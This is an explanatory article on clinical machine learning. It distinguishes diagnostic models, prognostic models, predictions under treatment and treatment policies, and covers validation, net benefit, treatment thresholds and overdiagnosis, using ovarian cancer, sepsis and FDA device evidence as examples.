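# From diagnosis to treatment recommendation in clinical machine learning

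## The four questions a clinical model can answer

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms, blood results or a scan, into a probability. Some are short equations that a doctor could work out by hand, and others are neural networks trained on images or millions of health records. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year, as Collins, Moons and colleagues note in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), the reporting standard for such studies. Doctors use them to decide which patients to test further, watch closely or treat.

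Choosing a treatment is the most demanding task for a model. A model might estimate the probability that a tumour is malignant, that the patient will die within five years, or that she would die within five years if she took a particular drug. These are different probabilities, and a model that estimates the first accurately may be unreliable for the third. Recommending the drug requires still more information, because the choice also depends on how much she minds the side effects.

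### Does she have the disease?

A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a disease or condition is present now. For example, when a scan shows a tumour on one of a woman's ovaries, her surgeons want to know before they operate whether it is malignant, because a malignant tumour calls for more extensive surgery. Let D be the disease (D = 1 if the tumour is malignant, D = 0 if it is benign) and X be everything the model receives about her. The model estimates P(D∣X), the probability of D given X, which is the probability of disease among patients with characteristics X.

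When a diagnostic model runs, the correct answer already exists, but nobody knows it until a pathologist examines the tissue some days later. The original TRIPOD statement, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015), calls this relationship cross-sectional because the model's inputs and the disease belong to the same moment. Diagnosis comes first because most treatment decisions depend on it.

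Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain how to score such a model with a real one, ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients who entered the study between 1999 and 2012. A later study tried the finished model on 894 other women, recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. This is external validation: testing a finished model on patients from another place, period or study. Internal validation stays within the population that supplied the development data, for instance by holding some patients back. (Machine-learning papers often use "validation data" for the data on which developers tune a model, so the word alone guarantees little.)

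Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, and ADNEX reached 0.91 in the 894 women. This means that if one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour are chosen at random, there is a 91% chance that the model gives the woman with the malignant tumour the higher probability of cancer. Random guessing would score 0.5. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the women it gives a 20% risk will turn out to have cancer. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a woman at extremely high risk would then appear to need no extensive surgery.

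Two further measures, sensitivity and specificity, need a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of malignant tumours that score at or above the cut-off, and specificity is the share of benign tumours that score below it. For ADNEX, experts often recommend a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour. A doctor with a flagged patient usually cares more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. This value depends heavily on how common the disease is.

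### What will happen under current care?

Suppose the tumour is malignant. The woman has surgery and platinum-based chemotherapy, the cancer returns, and it responds to platinum a second time. She now wants to know what to expect. A prognostic model estimates the probability of a future outcome within a stated period. Let Y = 1 if her cancer progresses or she dies within two years, and Y = 0 otherwise. The target is P(Y∣X), where X now includes what her doctors have learned since the first operation. The outcome has not yet occurred when the model makes its prediction. It becomes known after two years, though it may never be known for patients who drop out of follow-up.

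The change of timing also changes what may go into X. Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, analyze data on depression in 5,372 pregnant women. The variable most informative about a woman's depression score was her score on an anxiety questionnaire she filled in at the same time. A diagnostic model could use that score, but a model meant to forecast depression from the start of pregnancy could not. Keeping only the variables a clinic could easily have at that point left 15 candidates out of more than 83.

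A forecast of this kind carries a condition that its users easily overlook. Doctors were treating the patients in the records all along, so the model learns what van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call the risk "under current care": the risk if patients go on being treated as they were in the data. Let A stand for the treatment a patient actually received, with A = 1 for a certain drug and A = 0 for no drug. Then

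P(Y∣X) = P(Y∣X, A=1) × P(A=1∣X) + P(Y∣X, A=0) × P(A=0∣X)

The forecast is an average of the risks in treated and untreated patients, weighted by how often doctors gave the drug. In a hypothetical example, 40% of women like this one progress or die within two years with the drug and 70% without it. The correct forecast is then 46% in a hospital that gives the drug to 80% of these women and 64% in one that gives it to 20%. Each hospital's model could be perfectly calibrated for its own patients, but neither forecast would show what the drug would do for this woman.

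### Sepsis, on the border between diagnosis and forecast

The line between the first two questions is not always clear. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, and hospitals want to catch it early. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, offers a model that updates each patient's sepsis score every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and called their work a prognostic study. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same version on 198,494 encounters in another health system and called theirs a diagnostic study.

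Both labels are defensible, because no test shows when sepsis begins. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic once organ function had worsened around the time of a suspected infection, and they inferred suspicion from a doctor's order for a body fluid culture together with antibiotics. The recorded onset therefore depends partly on when a doctor became worried. For patients the model flagged correctly, the median time from alert to recorded onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four systems. Some of those alerts may have forecast sepsis that had not begun, while others may have diagnosed sepsis that nobody had noticed. The definition of sepsis also affects the score. When Dutta and colleagues compared the same model outputs with three official definitions, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94.

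*Clinical Predictive Modeling of Heart Failure* addresses the same difficulty in continuously monitored heart patients by proposing to use whether signs and symptoms of the disease are already present as the criterion. This helps less with sepsis, whose early signs are easy to mistake for something else. Anyone judging such a model probably learns more from asking which event is the endpoint, and how long before it the score has to rise, than from the study's label.

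The sepsis figures also show that a model with a respectable AUC can raise many false alarms. At the University of Michigan, the model had an AUC of 0.82, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 83% at one cut-off. About 41 of every 1,000 encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of those 41 and about 163 of the other 959, so its positive predictive value was 13%.

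### What would happen under each treatment?

Back to the woman with ovarian cancer. Her oncologist is considering a PARP inhibitor, a drug that blocks one of the enzymes cells use to repair DNA. She wants two numbers: her risk of progression or death within two years if she takes it, and the same risk if she does not. An estimate of a patient's risk if a named treatment were given, or withheld, whatever past doctors would have done, is a prediction under interventions. Write Yᵃ for the outcome she would have under treatment a, so that Y¹ is her outcome with the drug and Y⁰ her outcome without it. The targets are P(Y¹∣X) and P(Y⁰∣X), and the treatment effect for patients like her is the difference

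τ(X) = P(Y¹∣X) − P(Y⁰∣X)

Y is a bad outcome, so a negative τ(X) means the drug helps. If the women who got the drug did not otherwise differ from those who did not get it, the invented numbers above give τ(X) = 40% − 70%, or −30 percentage points.

The symbol *a* can stand for several different treatment strategies. In *Risk-based decision making*, Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023) ask modellers to specify in advance the population, the moment at which the model will be used, the treatment options, the outcome with its time horizon, and the predictors. They illustrate the options with a woman going into labour and the risk of serious harm to her or the baby over the next 72 hours. "Vaginal delivery" could mean vaginal delivery whatever happens, starting that way and leaving doctors free to switch to a caesarean as they usually would, or starting that way and switching as soon as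 the baby's heart rate becomes abnormal. Each strategy has its own risk. Similarly, "no drug" for the cancer patient could mean never giving the drug or just not giving it yet.

The correct answer is harder to obtain than for the first two questions. If she takes the drug, two years of follow-up will reveal Y¹, but Y⁰ will never be known. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. No record contains τ for a single patient, so researchers estimate its average over patients who share X, as *Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* (2026) explains.

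Switching a model's treatment input from "yes" to "no" may not show the treatment's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with the PREDICT equations, which researchers fitted to the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand to forecast cardiovascular disease within five years. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the estimated risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% if the medication entry is changed to "no". This does not mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk. Doctors most likely prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises cardiovascular risk by itself and which the model did not include. This distortion is called confounding, and it occurs when something influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. It is called confounding by indication when it arises because sicker patients are more likely to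 get the treatment. In symbols, P(Y∣X, A=a), the risk among people with characteristics X who happened to get treatment a, need not equal P(Yᵃ∣X), the risk if everyone with those characteristics got it.

A randomised trial removes the problem by assigning treatment at random. Apart from chance differences, the two groups then resemble each other in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. According to van Geloven and colleagues, ordinary predictive methods yield predictions under interventions only when applied to data from randomised trials. But trials are often too small for estimates tailored to individual patients, and their strict entry criteria exclude many patients. Methods also exist for estimating P(Yᵃ∣X) from ordinary records, but they rely on assumptions about what causes what. A diagnostic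 model can be checked against the pathologist's reports, but these estimates have no equivalent check. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, stress that no measure computed from such records can confirm the result.

### Which treatment should she get?

A treatment policy, written π(X), is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient based on their characteristics, X. One simple policy gives the drug whenever it lowers the two-year risk by more than some margin, say five percentage points. The margin accounts for side effects, cost and inconvenience. The data don't determine it, and another patient might reasonably want 15.

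Luijken and colleagues think it can be more useful to show doctor and patient the risks under each option than to recommend one. To call a policy optimal, someone must first assign a value to each outcome, and patients disagree about these values or change their minds. A policy that covers several decisions in a row also achieves its expected result only if doctors follow it at every stage, which they may not want to do.

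No single patient's record contains a correct answer against which to check a policy. Researchers can instead evaluate the policy's value, which is the average outcome if every patient received π(X). The most direct way is to randomly assign some patients to care guided by the policy and others to usual care, then compare outcomes when follow-up ends. Such evidence can be missing even in fields with many models. In *Artificial intelligence across oncologic theranostics*, Banala, Ezuddin and colleagues (2026) mapped 73 full reports on machine learning in radiopharmaceutical therapy, which treats cancer with radioactive drugs. Thirty-two concerned patient selection, response, prognosis, toxicity or logistics. None tested an AI-guided treatment policy prospectively.

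| Question | Type of model | Target | Correct answer in the data | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she have the disease? | Diagnostic model | P(D∣X) | Result of the reference test, such as the pathologist's report | Usually soon after the prediction |
| What will happen under current care? | Prognostic model | P(Y∣X) | What happened to her, under whatever treatment she received | At the end of the stated period |
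| What would happen under treatment a? | Prediction under interventions | P(Yᵃ∣X), and the difference τ(X) | Her outcome under the treatment she received; nothing for the alternative | At the end of the period for one treatment, never for the other |
| Which treatment should she get? | Treatment policy | π(X) | None for a single patient; only an average over many | When a trial of the policy ends, or earlier as an estimate that rests on assumptions |

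### "Prediction" and "predictive"

The literature does not consistently use different names for these four questions. In statistics and machine learning, as Costa and colleagues explain, a model "predicts" whenever it estimates something unknown, whether in the future or not. Hernán and colleagues accordingly count a program that recognises eye disease in a photograph of the retina as prediction, and reserve "counterfactual prediction" for questions about what would happen under a different course of action. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) instead calls diagnosis "classification" and uses "prediction" for future risk, prognosis and the probability of responding to a given treatment. So a paper that reports accurate "prediction" may have answered the first question, the second, or something that resembles the third. Even a good estimate of response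 to a treatment only half answers the third question if there is no estimate of how the same patients would have done without it.

Oncology uses "predictive" in a narrower sense. A prognostic marker shows who fares better or worse, while a predictive marker shows who benefits more from a particular treatment. *Predictive Biomarker*, from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group (a joint body of the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health), defines predictive markers more broadly, as those that show who is more likely to have a good or bad effect from a treatment. It gives mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 as an example, which is relevant to the woman with ovarian cancer because they can identify patients likely to respond to PARP inhibitors. In the notation above, both kinds of marker are parts of X. The risk itself varies with a prognostic marker, and τ(X) varies with a predictive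 one. Some markers are both prognostic and predictive.

*Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers*, by the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, uses survival curves to show that studying only treated patients will not generally separate prognostic from predictive markers. Suppose that 80% of patients with a marker survive two years on a new drug, against 50% of those without it. If survival on the standard drug is 70% with the marker and 40% without, the new drug adds ten percentage points in both groups. The marker is then no help in choosing between the drugs, though the new drug's results alone seemed to show that it identified the patients the drug helps. A marker can also look useless in the new drug's results when it does matter to the choice. If 80% survive on the new drug with or without the marker, but survival on the standard drug is 50% with it and 80% without, the new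 drug adds 30 points for patients with the marker and nothing for the rest.

The strict test is therefore a randomised trial that measures the marker in both arms and formally tests whether the treatment effect differs with it. In *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, Novacescu, Musta and colleagues (2026) apply this standard to the markers used in bladder cancer and know of none that meets it. The most promising is a blood test for fragments of tumour DNA, done after surgeons have removed the bladder. In a randomised trial, patients who tested positive lived longer with immunotherapy. Patients who tested negative were not randomised and received no immunotherapy. About one in nine of them relapsed within two years, and the trial could not show whether the drug would have helped them.

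## Why diagnostic models come first, and when a diagnosis is enough to choose treatment

Most clinical AI on the market helps doctors find or recognise disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026), in *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, sorted the 1,357 entries on the January 2026 list by function. Software that interprets images or signals, for example by marking possible tumours on a scan, made up 57.5%. Another 28.0% produced risk scores, alerts or predictions. Many of these also concern present disease, such as programs that alert a radiologist to a scan with an urgent finding. Treatment planning and support made up 7.7%. This software is typically used for radiotherapy planning, surgical navigation, implant sizing and dose calculation,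 and it mostly helps carry out a treatment that a doctor has already chosen.

### Why developers start with diagnosis

A model learns from examples with known answers, and hospitals have many diagnoses on record. Scans in a radiology archive usually come with a written report, and many patients also have a pathology result. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found that the FDA's radiology panel had reviewed 76.5% of AI authorisations up to the end of 2025, and that none had gone through a psychiatry panel. They suggest that one reason is DICOM, the standard format for storing and exchanging medical images, which makes it easier to assemble large, uniform, labelled collections. They did not test this explanation, and they also mention clearer rules and an established market for image software.

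Diagnostic labels are also available quickly. A developer who wants to forecast survival must wait for the outcomes or use old records, and care may have changed since those patients were treated. Diagnostic labels are sometimes wrong, but an expert can usually check them. If a model and a radiologist disagree, a second radiologist can look at the same image, and a pathologist can often examine the tissue.

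Treatment also has little chance to change the outcome that a diagnostic model predicts. No drug changes whether a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant between her ultrasound scan and the operation that settles the question, but her survival two years later depends on later treatment and on chance. *6 Risk Predictions*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that a diagnostic test could in principle reach an AUC of 1, while a forecast almost never can. A forecasting model with a lower AUC than a diagnostic model is therefore not necessarily a worse model.

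A diagnosis helps doctors choose treatment mainly because they can look up trials that enrolled people with the same disease. Croft, Altman and colleagues (2015), in *The science of clinical practice*, give the example of a feverish child. Most such children have infections that clear up by themselves, but if a doctor correctly diagnoses meningococcal meningitis, giving a specific antibiotic at once saves lives. A model that helped with this diagnosis would estimate P(D∣X) and need no information about the effects of antibiotics, because those are known from earlier research on people who have D. This works as long as the people the model identifies resemble the people in that research.

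### What developers have tested

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twenty of the 34 were for diagnosis, seven for screening, three for treatment guidance and four for other tasks.

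Abulibdeh and colleagues separately classified the trials by primary endpoint, the main result each trial set out to measure. Twenty-eight trials used diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate, a measure that stands in for the patient's health. Three measured a process such as workflow efficiency, and only three measured a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. These last three may not be the same three that tested treatment guidance. Most of the 34 trials were small, with fewer than 100 participants in nine and between 100 and 500 in 16. The headline figure is for "prospective" trials, but the detailed results list four of the 34 as retrospective.

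Abulibdeh and colleagues first ran an automated search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device and manufacturer names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages for the devices and searched PubMed for papers carrying those numbers. The count of 34 depends heavily on the summary pages, some of which the researchers could not read in full. A summary prepared for clearance is also unlikely to list a trial that began afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies and could not count tests that manufacturers did not disclose.

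A 2025 review, *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined the submission summaries of 717 radiology devices and found prospective testing for 33 of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only three of 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial. The two counts measure different things, since a company can test a device prospectively without registering a trial.

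The denominator is also uncertain. The FDA adds an entry for each regulatory decision, so successive versions of one product can have separate entries. Rowe and colleagues merged these repeats and reduced the 1,357 entries to 1,063 products. If all 34 devices with trials were different products, their share would rise from 2.5% to 3.2%.

The figure of three devices with patient-centred endpoints is probably a minimum. But even if the search missed nine out of ten such trials, the true number would be about 30, or roughly 2% of the list. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out, the lack of such trials does not show that the remaining devices are unsafe or ineffective. Abulibdeh and colleagues also did not examine devices without AI, so their results cannot show whether AI devices have less evidence behind them than other devices.

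### When accuracy is enough and when a trial is needed

A trial that measures only accuracy is enough for some devices but not for others. In 2006 Sarah Lord, Les Irwig and John Simes proposed a general rule for diagnostic tests. As Bossuyt summarises it, an accuracy study is enough if the new test is safer or more specific than the old one and about equally sensitive. Doctors then treat much the same patients as before, apart from some false positives, and earlier trials have already shown how treatment affects those patients. A more sensitive test finds extra cases, and the earlier trials may not have included patients like these. The earlier results apply to them only if the new test detects the same spectrum and subtypes of disease, or if patients respond similarly to treatment across that spectrum.

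Radiologists and a model can have equal sensitivity but find different cancers. If each finds 90 out of 100, they may have as few as 80 in common, and the ten that only the model finds may be of a different kind. Anyone applying the rule to an AI system should therefore compare which cancers are found as well as how many.

Staub, Lord, Irwig, Simes and colleagues (2012), in *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, say that extending a known treatment to extra cases found by a test rests on two assumptions. The extra patients must be at high enough risk for treatment to be worthwhile, and the treatment must have the same relative effect in them as it had in earlier trials. The benefit must also outweigh the harm to people with false positive results.

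Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast finds areas of cancer that conventional imaging misses, and women with these additional findings often have more extensive surgery. Women with false positive findings have extra biopsies and sometimes an unnecessary mastectomy. Staub and colleagues were not sure that the more extensive surgery improves health. They wanted evidence that women with additional findings have a higher risk of local recurrence, and that the relative benefit of more surgery is similar whatever the extent of the disease. Where doubt remains, they recommend randomised trials of the treatment in the women for whom its benefit is uncertain. Such a trial can leave out patients who would get the same treatment with either test.

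A test that spares people treatment raises the opposite worry, that some of the people it clears will have the disease. Staub and colleagues give the example of a rapid blood-clotting test that anaesthetists can use in the operating theatre to avoid unnecessary plasma transfusions. A false negative should do limited harm, because a patient who is visibly bleeding would get the plasma anyway. Researchers were nevertheless running a trial to confirm this.

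Some researchers want diagnostic tests to be evaluated in randomised trials far more often. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, call such trials the gold standard for showing that an intervention is effective and safe, and warn that people who take diagnostic tests for granted may be "seriously misled". Staub and colleagues agree that trials following patients from test to final outcome are ideal, but think they are rarely feasible. Such trials are even harder for software because, as Abulibdeh and colleagues note, the tested version may be obsolete by the time the trial ends.

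The usual alternative is to link accuracy studies to existing treatment trials. *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests* reviews evaluations of tests for 89 clinical indications, nearly all of which used this method in full or in part. A quarter of the evaluations ran into problems. Of these, 41% had an imperfect reference standard, and 18% involved a more accurate new test but had trouble judging how well treatment would work in the people who tested positive. The 2006 rule addresses this second problem. The other three quarters could still be wrong, because a plausible link can later turn out to be false. Still, requiring a trial for every new test would probably delay many useful ones, and the rule directs trials to the cases where existing evidence is weakest.

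### Overdiagnosis

The clearest reason for caution about extra cases is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the person. It differs from a false positive, in which the disease is absent. According to *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening*, the cancer may never progress far enough to cause symptoms, or it may progress so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains that treatment cannot help such a person but can still cause pain, complications and side effects. The diagnosis itself may cause anxiety and make insurance harder to get.

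An accuracy study cannot reveal overdiagnosis. The pathologist confirms that the cancer is real, so the case counts as a true positive, and finding many harmless cancers raises a model's measured sensitivity. Following individual patients rarely helps, because nobody can tell whether a treated cancer would have stayed harmless. Researchers have to estimate the rate of overdiagnosis in populations, most often by comparing the total number of cancers diagnosed over time with and without screening.

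Estimates of overdiagnosis vary widely. For breast cancer screening, *Mammographic screening* gives a range of 0 to 54% across all studies and 11 to 22% in randomised trials. For thyroid cancer, *Beyond Overdiagnosis* cites estimates that, in regions with high medical resources, almost half of cases in men and more than 80% in women may be overdiagnosed. Overdiagnosis occurs partly because better and more frequent imaging finds small lesions that doctors would once have missed. An AI system that finds still smaller lesions could add to the problem even if it scores well in every accuracy study.

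Developers can reduce the risk through their choice of label. A model trained to find any prostate cancer, for example, would also learn to find harmless ones. Only a small proportion of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, have high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. Doctors consider detecting low-grade cancer to be overdiagnosis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) therefore uses high-grade cancer as the target in its worked example of a prediction model.

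### How probable must the disease be?

Even a treatment that helps everyone with the disease may not be worth giving to everyone who might have it. Let p be the probability of disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has it, meaning how much better off that patient is with treatment than without. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. The expected gain from treating is then

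p × B − (1 − p) × H

Treatment is worthwhile when this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

pₜ = H / (H + B)

If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace the formula to the doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the reasoning to cases where a further test is available, which have two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test between them, where the result could change the decision.

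*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Harm is measured as the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, with estimates of 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors detect and treat, and 5 for an operation on a benign tumour. The benefit of detection is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. The 10% cut-off that experts often recommend for ADNEX would follow if the benefit were 45. Wynants and colleagues stress that reliable figures for these harms are rarely available and may differ between places. Where waiting lists are long, for instance, an unnecessary referral does extra harm by delaying care for someone who needs it.

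No statistical procedure can find the right threshold from accuracy data alone. Researchers sometimes pick the threshold that misclassifies the fewest patients, which treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad. For ADNEX that threshold was 31%. Sensitivity there was 88%, compared with 98% at the 6% threshold, so using 31% would miss ten more of every 100 women with cancer.

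Net benefit uses the threshold to put a model's hits and false alarms on one scale. Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006. The formula is

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease and w is the odds at the threshold, pₜ/(1 − pₜ). Since these odds equal H/B, w gives the harm of one unnecessary treatment as a fraction of the benefit of one necessary treatment.

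If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 160 of the other 800. At a threshold of 20%, the weight w on each false positive is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the 160 false positives cancel out 40 true positives. The net benefit is (180 − 40)/1,000 = 0.14. Treating everyone would reach all 200 patients with the disease, but the 800 unnecessary treatments would cancel out all 200 true positives, for a net benefit of 0, the same as treating nobody.

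A net benefit of 0.14 is as good as finding 14 patients with the disease in every 100 and treating nobody unnecessarily. Where doctors currently treat everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend reporting the number of unnecessary treatments avoided instead. For every 1,000 patients, using the model rather than treating everyone avoids 640 unnecessary treatments but misses 20 people who have the disease. At this threshold each missed case weighs as much as four unnecessary treatments, so the gain is equivalent to avoiding 640 − 80 = 560 unnecessary treatments with no missed cases.

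The answer changes with the threshold. In the table, the example's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, as they would for a test that gives only a yes or no.

| Treatment threshold | Unnecessary treatments that offset one true positive | Net benefit: treat those flagged | Net benefit: treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 0.177 | 0.184 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.162 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.140 | 0 |
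| 50% | 1 | 0.020 | −0.600 |

Below a threshold of about 3%, treating everyone is better than using the test, because the harm from the few cases it misses outweighs the harm from the unnecessary treatment it prevents. Above about 53%, treating nobody is better. A decision curve plots these comparisons across the thresholds that patients and doctors might reasonably choose. If a model gives probabilities, the analyst moves its cut-off with the threshold, so sensitivity and specificity change along the curve.

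Net benefit is a better guide to usefulness than the AUC, but any fault in the label still affects it. Each true positive counts the same, whether treatment would save the patient's life or do nothing. If a quarter of the 180 true positives in the example were overdiagnosed, only 135 would gain from treatment, and the other 45 would bring the number of unnecessary treatments to 205. At the same 20% threshold, the net benefit would fall from 0.14 to (135 − 205 × 0.25)/1,000, or about 0.08.

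### Should care start from prognosis instead?

Vickers, Basch and Kattan (2008) argue in *Against diagnosis* that medicine relies too much on diagnosis, which puts people into one of two groups even when the underlying measurement is continuous. For example, doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes when fasting blood glucose exceeds 6.9 mmol/L. Two people just either side of that cut-point have nearly the same risk of complications, while two people well above it may have very different risks because of their age, smoking or blood pressure. The cut-point also stays the same whatever the patient prefers, whereas the threshold pₜ depends on how the patient weighs benefit against harm.

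Croft and colleagues develop this into a proposal to organise care around prognosis. Doctors would ask what is likely to happen to the patient and what could improve that outcome, and would use the diagnosis as one piece of evidence among others. Guidelines on statins, which lower cholesterol, have already moved from recommending treatment for high cholesterol to recommending it for a high risk of heart attack and stroke. Croft and colleagues also blame overdiagnosis on "underprognosis", the failure to ask whether finding an abnormality will do the patient any good.

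They cite a trial of diabetes screening in which ten-year mortality was similar whether or not people were invited for screening. They suggest one explanation: only people diagnosed with diabetes got systematic help with blood pressure and cholesterol, although everyone invited was at raised risk. This is plausible, but the trial did not test care based on overall risk. A back pain trial provides more direct evidence. Doctors sorted patients by their risk of lasting disability and gave more intensive care to those with a poorer outlook, which was effective and cost-effective compared with the best current practice.

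The back pain example also shows why diagnosis remains necessary. Before sorting patients by risk, doctors first look for rare causes that need urgent treatment, such as a tumour pressing on the spinal cord. They could not tell from a high risk of disability that they should look for a tumour, or how to treat one. A child with meningitis and a child with a burst appendix might face the same risk of death, but the first needs antibiotics and the second needs an operation. A diagnosis provides information about causes, which often helps doctors choose a treatment. Once researchers had identified the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as a cause of stomach ulcers, doctors could cure many ulcers with antibiotics. Even an accurate forecast of which ulcers would return would not have suggested this treatment.

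Croft and colleagues accept much of this. They expect diagnosis to dominate in serious acute illness, and they recognise that a label can help patients make sense of their symptoms and get support and benefits. They also warn that forecasts could create a new kind of overmedicalisation, with healthy people under lifelong surveillance for small risks. Doctors also often convert a forecast into low, medium or high risk, which brings back the arbitrary cut-points.

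The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because many treatment decisions need both kinds of information. Let M be the risk of a bad outcome without treatment in a patient who has the disease, and let RRR be the relative risk reduction, the fraction of those outcomes that treatment prevents. Treatment then lowers the risk by M × RRR. If it also causes harm of equal seriousness with probability h, treating a patient with a certain diagnosis is worthwhile when M × RRR exceeds h, or

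M > h / RRR

The doctor uses the diagnosis to decide which trials to consult for RRR, and a prognostic model can help estimate M. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive this second threshold for cases where the disease is already established, or where doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent. Using the probability of disease in such cases would count the same event twice.

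For the first three to six months after a blood clot in a vein, for example, the diagnosis is enough to choose treatment in almost every patient. Trials have shown that clots very often return without anticoagulant drugs and that the drugs prevent most of these recurrences, so only a clear contraindication such as active bleeding rules them out. Later the risk of recurrence falls but the drugs can still cause serious bleeding, so the diagnosis alone is no longer enough to choose treatment.

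Suppose that over the next five years the drugs would prevent 80% of recurrences and cause bleeding as serious as a recurrence in 4% of patients. The threshold is then 4%/80%, or 5%. A patient with a 15% risk of recurrence should continue, and one with a 3% risk should stop. If a patient considers a serious bleed four times as bad as another clot, the threshold rises to 20%, and they should stop even at a 15% risk. For this calculation to hold, the drugs must prevent the same fraction of clots at every level of risk, and M must be the risk without treatment, not the risk under current care.

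## Validating a diagnosis and validating a forecast

A treatment threshold helps only if the probability doctors compare with it is accurate. To check this, researchers run the finished model on patients whose true diagnosis or outcome they know or can wait to learn. The steps are the same for diagnostic and prognostic models, but the right choice at each step and the mistakes that distort the results differ.

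| Step | Diagnostic model | Prognostic model |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | People in whom a doctor suspects the disease | People at the same point in their illness who have not yet had the outcome |
| Moment of prediction | When the doctor would use the result | A fixed starting point, such as the day of diagnosis |
| Truth | A reference test for everyone, close to the time of the prediction | Follow-up of everyone to a stated time horizon |
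| Permitted inputs | What the doctor knows before the reference test | What the doctor knows at the starting point |
| Performance | AUC, calibration, sensitivity and specificity | AUC and calibration at the horizon, with allowance for incomplete follow-up |
| New sites | Other scanners, laboratories and referral habits | The same, plus other treatments and more recent years |

### Who enters the study, and when

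The easiest way to assemble a diagnostic study is to collect scans from people with confirmed cancer and from healthy volunteers. Almost any model will separate these two groups well, because the cancers tend to be advanced and the volunteers have few of the cysts, scars and infections that can look like cancer. In a clinic, doctors will use the model on people with doubtful findings, and its sensitivity, specificity and AUC will usually be lower there, a problem known as spectrum bias. Studies can avoid it by enrolling consecutive patients with suspected cancer.

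A sample of consecutive patients can still include many who are easy to rule out. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 among patients over 69. Sepsis occurred in 7.0% of stays in that age group and 0.7% among patients under 34, so part of the overall AUC probably comes from ranking old patients above young ones, which doctors can do without a model.

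The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied also differed in their mix of patients. The AUC was 0.90 and 0.92 in the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and 0.82 and 0.85 in the two specialist centres where most began later. Sepsis that develops on a ward is more complex and harder to predict.

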